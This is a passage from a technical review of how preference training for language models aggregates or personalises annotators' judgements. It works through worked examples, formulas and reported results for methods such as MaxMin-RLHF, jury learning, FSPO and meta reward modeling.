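If the model chose only between these two drafts, a manager who asked for one email a day would get the gentle one about once every 13 years. With $\beta=1$, the model would keep the original 70/30 split. The reference model makes little difference when $\beta$ is small. Even if the reference model had favoured B by nine to one, the trained model would favour A by about 530 to one.

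*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) covers the extreme case, in which training does not keep the model close to the reference model, and the model writes only text the majority prefers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, calls this outcome "preference collapse".

In practice, training may stop short of the exact solution or overshoot it. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* that the penalty for moving away from the reference model tends to have too little effect in DPO, and that the trained model tends to drift towards near-certain choices. This can easily happen when each pair has only one judgement, because the chosen text has won every recorded comparison and the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain.

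A pooled reward model can fit a small group badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained one on two groups of simulated users with different tastes and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices but 42% of the smaller group's, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated users had the opposed tastes of P-SOUPS, so the drop is likely to be smaller for real groups.

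Pooling doesn't always favour the majority, however. Suppose a third draft opens with an apology. Sixty managers rank the drafts blunt, gentle, apologetic, and forty rank them gentle, apologetic, blunt. If the developer collects each pair equally often, the blunt draft wins 60% of its comparisons. The gentle draft wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of its comparisons with the apologetic one, which averages to 70%. The pooled model therefore gives the gentle draft the highest score, although 60 of the 100 managers like the blunt one best.

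This result matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and *Differential Voting* (2026) both describe pooled Bradley-Terry training as a Borda-like rule. Such a rule can fail to choose an option that beats every rival head to head, and adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. The result also depends on which pairs are compared. If the developer never compared the blunt draft with the apologetic one, the blunt draft would win. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this dependence with three groups whose combined preferences form a cycle.

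Pooled training also gives uncertain people more influence on the average score than confident ones, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows for a simplified model. On a given pair, a person who chooses A with probability $p$ has weight $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for someone equally likely to choose either option and about 0.05 for someone who chooses A 95% of the time. Once people choose A nearly every time, caring even more can hardly change their choices, so a small group with strong feelings may count for less than its share of the population.

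People who supply more judgements also gain more influence. In the conference example from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, reviewers who write more reviews have more say in the assistant's default style. These reviewers tend to be senior, at top institutions and native speakers of English. Giving every reviewer equal weight removes this advantage but makes the estimate noisier, because reviewers who wrote very few reviews then count as much as those who wrote many.

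### Choosing whose predictions count

Under both voting and pooling, the make-up of the annotator pool decides whose taste prevails, often without anyone having chosen it. Jury learning makes that choice explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed it for classifying online comments as toxic or not, and it works in four steps:

1. The developer trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any new comment.
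2. The developer specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women and a third are Black.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description and predicts each juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues invited moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for a hypothetical site. On average, the share of non-White members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, who were 74% White. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, and the original annotators had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest. The system predicted the chosen jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

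This method most obviously disadvantages people who get no seat on the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that others can object. Lerner and colleagues use a simpler, related method in which each group's classifier always gets one vote.

A year later, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated the choice of jurors. One of their models identifies the group that a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. The error in predicting the group's average rating was 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about individual annotators. The main weakness was identifying the group, which the system got exactly right for only 58 of 100 comments.

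The study used older models, but its premise still matters for fair content because people like Mr Hussain, who receive or appear in a text, may be a tiny share of the annotators who judged it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to flag comments for human review. They warn that predicting a group's opinion can make the group look unanimous, and that predictions can't replace recruiting its members.

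Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, are more pessimistic about fixing the problem after the data have been collected. They used HateXplain, in which three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on the majority label and another on the proportions of the three votes. A third classifier had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to classify a post. All three were right on at least 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on, but on only 55% to 58% of disputed ones. The third classifier did worst on disputed posts.

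This is weaker evidence against modelling individuals than it seems. Averaging the 106 outputs pools the annotators again at the final step. The scoring also treats the majority label as correct, so a classifier that predicted the minority label would be marked wrong. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because when the three original annotators split two to one, even one of them picked at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. HateXplain has no information on annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers couldn't test jury learning. They also didn't test reward models.

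They also found that among pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words as their reason. This suggests that they read the post alike but drew the line between the labels in different places. When the majority-trained classifier was wrong on such posts, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier with separate outputs. Predicting individuals' judgements may therefore help a system detect contested cases, even if it doesn't help settle them.

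The choice of annotators also affects generated text, though perhaps modestly. When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and from men, the models trained on women's feedback scored about 0.035 lower on toxicity. Emotional-awareness scores were nearly 0.05 higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and with feedback from White participants than from Black participants. Using all ratings instead of the majority vote changed toxicity scores more, by 0.084. The emotional-awareness result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standard may be closer to some groups' idea of emotional awareness than to others'.

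### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer can also set the weights by a rule: improve the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues call their version MaxMin-RLHF. It starts with several reward models and no group labels. The training procedure assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains one language model to maximise

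$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, the procedure finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise it.

Suppose the 70 managers who prefer draft A and the 30 who prefer draft B each give their favourite a score of 1 and the other draft 0. Writing either draft more than half the time would lower the score of the group that prefers the other. With a neutral reference model, the best solution is therefore to write each draft half the time. The solution would be the same if the managers had split 99 to 1, because the rule ignores group size.

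The results are better when one text can please both groups. In a test on film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The pooled model wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin model wrote short positive ones. In tests on P-SOUPS tastes, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the untrained model. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the MaxMin model won 57% of comparisons by each group's standards. The pooled model trained on a ten-to-one mixture won 55% by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The smaller groups gained without any visible loss to the larger ones, but these tests used only 50 prompts and simulated users who fell neatly into two groups.

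People's choices reveal only the differences between scores within a group, so they can't show which group is worst off. To compare groups, developers have to put the scores on a common scale by some other means.

Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing prediction errors. Their group-robust method minimises the DPO loss of the group where that loss is highest. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, with a correction that keeps groups with little data from being underweighted. Developers must know each annotator's group and add it to the prompt, which lets the finished model write differently for different groups.

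In a test on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served countries were behind before preference training, so an equal share of the new data would not necessarily have helped them catch up. However, the researchers used each country's most popular answer as the chosen text, so Nigerians who disagreed with most other Nigerians had no more say than before.

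Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance the two. Their method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and equally easy to learn. If one group's members answered at random, no model could get their average loss below 0.69, and the method might keep adding weight to that group without helping it.

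### One shared model or many personal ones

Every method described so far uses one model to serve people who want different things. If 70 of 100 managers want a blunt draft and 30 want a gentle one, a model that always writes the blunt draft satisfies only the 70. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a training term that would make the model reproduce the 70/30 split on questions of opinion or taste. The 30 would then get a gentle draft 30% of the time, but the average share of managers who get what they want would fall from 70% to 58%. An even split would lower it to 50%. A model given each manager's preference could in principle satisfy all 100.

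In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues against pooling because a pooled model serves an average user who may not exist. People whose tastes are unusual in several ways, such as formality, detail and tone, lose out on all of them at once. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation can help these people without making anyone else worse off. That is plausible for the length of an explanation, but less so for a manager's emails to tenants, because the tenants have to accept the style the manager prefers.

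Part of the argument rests on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It says that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can always meet four conditions:

- The collective ranking is consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The order of A and B doesn't depend on how people rank a third option.
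- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

In the example with three drafts, pooling broke the third condition. The gentle draft came first only because the apologetic draft was in the comparison.

Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem as motivation but says that it doesn't transfer directly. The theorem concerns rankings of separate options, with no information about how strongly people feel, while preference training fits continuous scores to the probabilities of people's choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likewise calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive". A language model can also write sometimes A and sometimes B, so it doesn't have to commit to one ranking. The lesson that no way of pooling judgements is neutral still carries over. This doesn't show that personal models are better, since they have drawbacks that the theorem doesn't address.

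A shared default can also change how people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to complete culturally grounded writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western writing styles and improved their efficiency less than they improved Americans'. The experiment can't show how much of this comes from pooled preferences, because a model can also pick up a Western style from the text it is trained on before preference training. If that text is the main source, better pooling alone won't remove the effect.

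There is still a good case for a shared model. Regulators and researchers can audit one model far more easily than millions of variants, and people can know what to expect from it. Detailed personal profiles make manipulation easier, and a system that always adapts to its user may rarely challenge that user's views. Gârbacea takes these objections seriously and responds that personalisation should apply to features such as tone and format, while accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Cost is now a weaker objection because one graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared model.

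Another argument, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) attributes to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that annotators judge whether a text meets the standards of an assistant's role, such as being helpful and harmless, rather than express their personal desires. On this view, combining their judgements makes sense because they are all applying the same standards. This fits the trained labellers of Reddit TL;DR better than the participants in PRISM, who rated replies to their own questions.

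Pooling also has a statistical advantage that does not appear in the 70/30 example, because the example assumes that the developer already knows what each manager likes. Eight choices, some of them careless, give a system little information about one person, but pooled judgements may provide a great deal about people in general. Most people want correct facts and readable sentences, and a model can learn that from everyone's judgements. A personalised system therefore usually starts from a shared model, and its designers have to decide how much a person's few choices should change it.

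## How a model learns one person's preferences from a few judgements

A personalised system learns from other people how tastes vary, then uses the property manager's eight choices to estimate where her tastes fall within that range. Her choices can enter the system through the prompt, a user vector (a short list of numbers that a shared model takes as an extra input), or the weights of a scoring formula.

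### Three uses of the same eight choices

The simplest system copies the eight pairs into the prompt, marks the drafts she chose and asks the language model for a ninth email. The model doesn't change, and she can undo the personalisation by deleting the examples. Some systems first turn the choices into written rules, such as "keep it short" and "don't apologise". SynthesizeMe, which Cai, Li and colleagues test in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), reasons over a person's past choices to write a description of that person, then gives it to a language model that judges new texts. *P-GenRM* (2026) infers which qualities matter to each user, such as depth, nuance or sensitivity. The manager can read and correct rules like these, but a written rule can make a weak pattern look definite. For example, "don't apologise" is little more than a guess if only two of her sixteen drafts opened with an apology.

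Other methods pass the choices through a network that outputs a user vector. With two numbers per person, the manager might land at (0.9, −0.4) and a colleague with opposite tastes at (−0.8, 0.5). Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Training adjusts the network until a shared reward model, reading the vector along with a text, predicts people's choices well. There are several versions of this idea:

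- Variational preference learning (VPL) outputs a range of plausible vectors, which can stay wide when the choices are few or inconsistent.
- PAL describes each person as a mixture of a few prototype users.
- P-RLHF, the method in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, trains the vectors together with the language model and gives a generic vector to anyone it knows nothing about.
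- Group preference optimisation (GPO) reads the past judgements directly and predicts the next one. It is a kind of neural process, a network trained to read a small set of examples and predict the rest.

The third approach scores texts with a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Everyone shares the scoring functions $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are personal. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls the shared functions reward features. Suppose there are two, brevity and friendliness. A short, brisk draft scores 1 and 0 on them, and a longer, friendly draft scores 0 and 1. If the manager's weights are 1.6 and 0.4, the drafts score 1.6 and 0.4 overall, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the short one a 77% chance of being preferred. In a real system, training produces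 features without names, and they may not match any quality a person could describe.

Once the features are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which can work with few examples. Learning the right features is harder. Barreto and colleagues took features from a pooled reward model and fitted personal weights to them. With simulated users, this did no better than the pooled model. Pooled training had apparently not kept the features on which users differed, so developers need to record from the start who made each judgement.

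The model also has to allow for dislikes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that with a single feature and no negative weights, every user's scores are a positive multiple of that feature, so the model can't represent someone who dislikes what another person likes. Allowing negative weights fixes this, as does adding a second feature that is the opposite of the first.

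The simplest way to use personal scores is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes several candidate texts and the system sends the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues tested this with up to 40 candidates per prompt, using weights fitted to 30 choices. Simulated users preferred the personalised picks to the pooled model's picks, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates.

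### Training a model to use the choices in its prompt

Language models can fail to infer a person's taste from examples. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices made by each simulated user, and neither model predicted further choices better than chance. Reward features reached about 70% accuracy with the same ten choices. Both language models are old, and the simulated users had odd tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, so the test may understate what current models can do for real people.

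Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) gives a model practice at this. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on invented users, whose descriptions and choices came from larger language models. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick an invented user.
2. Put a random handful of that user's choices in the prompt, followed by a new question.
3. Adjust the model so that, after this prompt, the answer the user chose becomes more probable and the rejected answer less probable.
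4. Move on to another user, and draw a fresh handful of choices whenever the same user comes up again.

Different users often want opposite answers to the same question, so the model can do well for all of them only by using each user's choices in the prompt. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn from a few examples. When a real person uses the system, it puts their choices in the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

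For step 3, the main version uses a relative of DPO called IPO. Let $h$ be the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, without the factor $\beta$. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen text and away from the rejected one. The IPO loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but the IPO loss is lowest when $h$ reaches a fixed target (5 when $\beta=0.1$) and rises beyond it. FSPO performed similarly with both losses, winning 82.6% of comparisons when trained with IPO and 81.3% when trained with DPO.

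The model can also write a description of the user first, then answer the question using both that description and the user's choices. During training, the researchers reward descriptions that are close to the invented user's true description.

Eight choices can't support a very detailed description. Each has two possible outcomes, so eight can distinguish at most $2^8=256$ kinds of user, while singling out one of 1,500 users would take at least eleven. The model fills in the rest with traits that usually go together. In one published example, the invented user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and dark humour. The model described a thoughtful, "nature-loving" person who cares about sustainability, and suggested volunteering at community gardens and nature reserves. Singh and colleagues consider the two descriptions a good match, and they do share an interest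 in meeting people and having new experiences. But the true description mentions neither nature nor the environment, and the model based much of its answer on them.

The largest test used 1,500 invented users and general questions, such as what to do at the weekend. Given each user's true description, GPT-4o judged whether the method's answer suited that user better than the original model's.

| Method | Information about the user | Comparisons won |
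|---|---|---|
| Original model with choices in the prompt | Choices | 63.2% |
| VPL | Choices | 67.3% |
| Pooled model (IPO) | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Choices | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true description | Everything | 90.9% |

The pooled model beat the original 72% of the time without any information about the user. Much of FSPO's advantage over the original model may therefore come from training on this kind of question and answer, not from personalisation. FSPO's win rate also rose with the number of choices it was given, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. On these figures, FSPO needed more than four choices to do better than the pooled model.

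Results were even higher where users differed in obvious ways. In explaining things at a user's level of education, FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons with five levels and 91.8% with 550 more varied users. Putting the choices in the original model's prompt alone won 92.4% and 81.4%.

Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on 50 real people recruited through Prolific. Each made nine choices and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They chose FSPO's answer over the original model's in 68% of comparisons, and over the answer from a model trained to imitate the dataset's preferred answers in 72%. The first version of the paper, by Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), had 25 participants and reported 71% and 72%.

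These results show that a model trained on invented users can write answers that real people like, but not how much the nine choices contributed. To measure that, the study could have included either the pooled model, which had won 72% of comparisons on simulated users, or answers based on someone else's choices. The study also kept the compared answers similar in length, in plain paragraphs and with the same number of suggestions. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed differences in length and layout, which *Diverging Preferences* found to be among the most common reasons for disagreement. The study is therefore better evidence about recommending hobbies than about matching the manager's style.

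### Learning where to start

The personal weights in a reward-feature model need protection from chance patterns. If the system fits them freely to eight choices, one hurried click can change them a lot. Meta Reward Modeling, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, learns starting weights from which one small step is enough to suit most people. During training, it does the following:

1. It gives each user the same starting weights, $w_0$.
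2. It takes one step from there, using a tenth of that user's judgements.
3. It tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. It changes both the starting weights and the shared features so that the adjusted weights would have done better on that test.

A new user needs only the second step, applied to whatever judgements they have given. In its simplest form, the step is

$$w_u=w_0+\alpha\sum_j\big(1-\sigma(w_0\cdot d_j)\big)\,d_j$$

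where $d_j$ is the chosen text's features minus the rejected text's features in judgement $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. As in other preference training, surprising choices have the most effect.

Suppose the starting weights are 1 for both brevity and friendliness, so the system predicts that the manager is equally likely to pick the short draft or the friendly one. Suppose all eight pairs also differ in the same way, so $d_j$ is (1, −1) for the seven short drafts she chose and (−1, 1) for the friendly one. The sum is then (3, −3). With $\alpha=0.2$, her weights become 1.6 and 0.4, and the predicted chance that she picks the short draft rises from 50% to 77%. With $\alpha=0.1$ it rises to 65%, and with $\alpha=0.3$ to 86%, close to the 88% of the time she actually picked it. The larger the step, the more weight her choices get relative to other people's tastes.

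The method also gives extra weight to users who are hard to learn. If $L_u$ is the loss on user $u$ after the personal step, training multiplies that loss by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold between easy and hard users, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\tau=0.7$, a user with a loss of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.60 and one with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.40. Cai and colleagues processed two users at a time in their main tests, so the user the model predicted worse got more weight.

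They compared the method with a pooled model and several personalised ones on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. They trained on judgements from half of the users and used the other half's judgements only for personalisation and testing.

| Method | How it uses a person's judgements | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Ignores whose they are | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| SynthesizeMe (with extra training) | Written description | 64.4% | 68.1% |
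| GPO | Reads them directly | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | User vector | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| LoRe | Weights on shared features | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights from a learned start | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| The same, with a newer base scorer | Weights from a learned start | 65.3% | 69.6% |

On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling reaches 65.3% accuracy against the pooled model's 64.4%, but it uses a newer base scorer. With the same base scorer as the pooled model, it reaches 64.9%, or one more correct prediction in every 200. None of the other personalised methods beat the pooled model on PRISM. *PEBS* (2026), which trained a pooled model separately, reports 64.0% on 278 PRISM users who took no part in training, so the pooled baseline isn't unusually strong or weak.

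The learned start matters more than any other part of the method. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's, so naive personalisation can serve people worse than no personalisation. Giving hard users extra weight added only about 0.4 percentage points overall and 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth of new users. Concentrating on the hardest tenth instead of the hardest half lowered accuracy for everyone, including the hardest users.

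Even with the full method, average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance could explain a figure this low, so these people don't necessarily have unusual tastes. The PRISM data in *PEBS* contain about 19 preference judgements per person, which would leave roughly ten for testing. If the method had a 65% chance of predicting each judgement correctly for every user, and each user had ten independent test judgements, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by chance. Researchers would need more test judgements per person to tell which users the method really fails.

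### Why the gains shrink with real people

The potential benefit of personalisation depends on how much people disagree and how consistent they are. Suppose that a share $s$ of people lean towards the more popular text, and that everyone follows their own leaning with probability $q$. A perfect pooled model predicts a choice correctly with probability $sq+(1-s)(1-q)$, and a perfect personalised model with probability $q$. The difference is

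$$(1-s)(2q-1)$$

If simulated users split evenly in their leanings and always follow them, so that $s=0.5$ and $q=1$, personalisation can add 50 percentage points. If 90% of people lean the same way and each follows their leaning 80% of the time, it can add only 6 points. Both figures assume the system knows everyone's leanings, but in practice it has to estimate them from a few noisy choices.

Simulated users tend to score high on both factors. Dong and colleagues found that they disagree with one another much more often than real annotators do. Simulated users are also more consistent. Barreto and colleagues' users applied a fixed formula to every pair. Singh and colleagues refined the descriptions of their invented users until these settled most choices. The remaining randomness fell from a level equivalent to making the same choice about 66% of the time to one equivalent to about 97%.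 In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, real people's answers fitted a figure of about 80%.

A more direct test is to give each user someone else's fitted preferences and see whether performance drops. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that users' own preferences had an advantage of 0.33 over other users' on one data split. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, another collection of real people's judgements, the advantage was about zero. If swapping preferences makes no difference, any gain over a pooled model must come from something else, such as better shared features. Cai and colleagues tested their method with several parts removed but didn't test a swap, so it is unclear how much of their half-point gain comes from learning individual preferences.

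PRISM's participants may still have individual tastes. They wrote their own prompts, so one person's judgements may cover several unrelated topics, and the 50-word limit on replies removed much of the variation in style. The methods also miss some real differences. The swap test study included artificial users with known preferences, and its method still matched about half of them to another user's preferences.

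Singh and colleagues report a very different result on PRISM, where FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices and a pooled model predicted 61.7%. FSPO's score is about 18 points above the best figure from Cai and colleagues, and higher than a perfect model would reach if PRISM participants were only as consistent as the people in the retest. Their paper describes the FSPO test in a single paragraph. Until someone reproduces the result with the same division of users and judgements as the other studies, it is weak evidence that personalisation works so much better on real people. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) also calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, and cites work in which pooled models often matched or beat them.

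### Learning from a person's own writing

Researchers have had more success when they have samples of a person's writing. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information, while a single email from the manager shows her greeting, sentence length, punctuation and favourite phrases. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trains a reward model to reason about a few samples of a person's writing before it judges whether a new text fits that person. The model was right 93.8% and 94.6% of the time on two collections of texts by known authors, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for a general-purpose reward model of the same size.

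This is a different task from predicting choices. People don't necessarily enjoy reading text that sounds like their own, and a student may want explanations that are nothing like their essays. But when an assistant drafts emails in the manager's name, her own emails may be a better guide than her choices between someone else's drafts.

Writing samples don't come with the rejected alternatives that DPO needs. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, point out that many systems create their own pairs. These systems have the model write several texts, then treat the most probable as chosen and the least probable as rejected, with probabilities measured relative to the reference model. But a probable text doesn't necessarily suit the user.

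Jin and colleagues work out how a training step on such a pair changes the average quality of the model's texts for that user. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be scores for how well the supposedly chosen and rejected texts suit the person. At the start of training, and assuming that the two texts pull the model's parameters in roughly unrelated directions, the change is approximately

$$\frac{C\beta}{2}\,(q^+-q^-)$$

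where $C$ is a positive constant. If the model's most probable email scores 0.5 for resembling the manager's style and its least probable scores 0.6, the difference is negative and the step makes future emails less like hers. The DPO loss would still fall, so a developer who watched only the loss would think that training was going well. Jin and colleagues therefore choose pairs by their suitability scores, and report better stylistic match than with standard versions of DPO. The scores have to come from somewhere, however. If they measure only word overlap with old emails, the model learns to reuse her words whether or not they fit the new situation.

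A personal reward model may add very little when the language model's prompt already contains information about the user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a model wrote 64 candidate texts with the user's profile in its prompt, and several personalised reward models picked the best. Replacing the user's fitted parameters in these reward models with another user's changed the overlap between the chosen text and what the user really wrote by at most 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 64 texts already suited the user because of the profile in the prompt, so the reward models were only picking the best of them.

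### How many annotators, and how varied

All these methods depend on the people who supplied the training judgements. A developer with money for 1,000 judgements could ask 20 annotators for 50 each or 1,000 annotators for one each. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can differ from its average loss over the whole population. For a given model, with $m$ annotators who make $n$ judgements each, the difference is at most

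$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $g=\ln(2/\delta)$. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one judgement to the next for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More judgements per annotator shrink only the first of these. More annotators shrink the whole bound.

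As an illustration, take a loss between 0 and 1, a within-person variance of 0.04, a between-person variance of 0.01 and 95% confidence. These are the bounds for three ways to spend the same 1,000 judgements:

| Annotators | Judgements each | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

With only 20 annotators, the bound would stay at about 0.15 even with unlimited judgements from each, because the developer would still know little about everyone else.

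The theory favours one judgement per person, but personalisation needs more. To learn that people who like short emails also tend to dislike apologies, a system needs at least two judgements from the same person. Methods like FSPO and Meta Reward Modeling need enough judgements from each user to adapt on some and test on the rest. It therefore makes sense to recruit many annotators and ask each for a modest number of judgements. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, predictions for new users improved as the number of annotators grew, and 30 choices from a new user were enough for good results.

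Having many annotators doesn't help much if they all want the same things. Kang studies when weighted-sum models can learn to pick each user's best text and eventually stop making mistakes. This depends on whether the users are varied enough for their weights, taken together, to cover every direction in which an error in the shared features could change someone's best text.

Suppose there are two features, brevity and friendliness, and three annotators give them weights of (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The annotators differ in how strongly they feel, but all care about friendliness twice as much as brevity. From their judgements, a model can learn the combination of the two features but very little about each one separately. Adding an annotator with weights of (2, 1) makes it possible to tell the features apart. In general, Kang shows that this is possible if the annotators' weight vectors span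 all the dimensions, which takes at least as many annotators as there are features.

If the users are varied enough, the total loss from the model's mistakes stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If they aren't, every learning method in the broad class Kang considers has cases where the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. The theorems assume a fixed set of users who all give feedback, and a clear gap between each person's favourite text and the next best. They also don't guarantee fast learning. In Kang's simulation with ten users and ten features, the mistakes had levelled off within 200,000 rounds, an average of 20,000 choices per user.

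The choice of annotators therefore limits whom a system can later adapt to, and so how equally it can serve people. If no annotator cared whether an email opened with a first name, the model would have nothing from which to learn a feature for it. The manager's eight choices couldn't add one, because they only set her weights on features learned from other people's disagreements.

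## Why people with uncommon preferences are learned less accurately

A system that has learned the right features can still be wrong about someone with rare tastes, because it combines a few ambiguous choices with what most people like. Suppose that 85% of property managers like brisk emails (type A) and 15% like gentle, detailed ones (type B). The system uses these shares to estimate a new manager's type. People sometimes choose against their own taste, so each judgement points to the right type only 70% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real tastes don't fall neatly into two types.

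Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the manager is type B:

$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{judgements})}{P(A\mid\text{judgements})}=\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{b-a}$$

Here $b$ is the number of judgements that point to type B and $a$ the number that point to type A. If her first two judgements both point to B, the odds of type B are 0.96 to 1, so the system still rates type A as slightly more likely. A third judgement pointing to B makes type B more likely. A type B manager makes three such judgements in a row only 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), so after three judgements the system misclassifies 66% of type B managers as type A. It misclassifies a type A manager as type B only when all three of her judgements point to B, which happens 3% of the time.

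| Judgements | Type B managers taken for A | Type A managers taken for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 8 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 1% |
| 20 | 11% | Under 1% |

The system's reasoning is statistically sound. If it ignored the shares and went by the majority of the three judgements, it would misread 22% of managers of each type. Using the shares cuts the overall error rate to 12% but triples the error rate for type B. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the system that serves type B managers worse.

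Personalised reward models rarely sort people into types, but many of them start from a typical user and move away as evidence comes in. *PEBS* does this explicitly for PRISM participants' use of the rating slider, since some people rate harshly and others use only part of the scale. Its estimate for each person is a weighted average of that person's own pattern and the population's, where the weight on the person's own pattern is

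$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

$\tau^2$ measures how much people differ from one another, and $V$ is the uncertainty in this person's own estimate, which falls as they rate more texts. If the two are equal after five ratings, for example, the weight on the person's own estimate is 17% after one rating, 50% after five and 80% after twenty. At any given weight, the error is larger for people further from the average. At 50%, someone who typically rates 20 points below average gets predictions about 10 points too high, while someone 2 points below average gets predictions about 1 point too high.

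Pulling each person's estimate towards the population makes predictions more accurate on average. Across 1,394 participants, the typical prediction error on the 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one pattern for everyone, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person and 23.3 with the weighted average. The weighted average was more accurate than the separate fit for 77% of participants.

### A simulated user who disagrees with the majority

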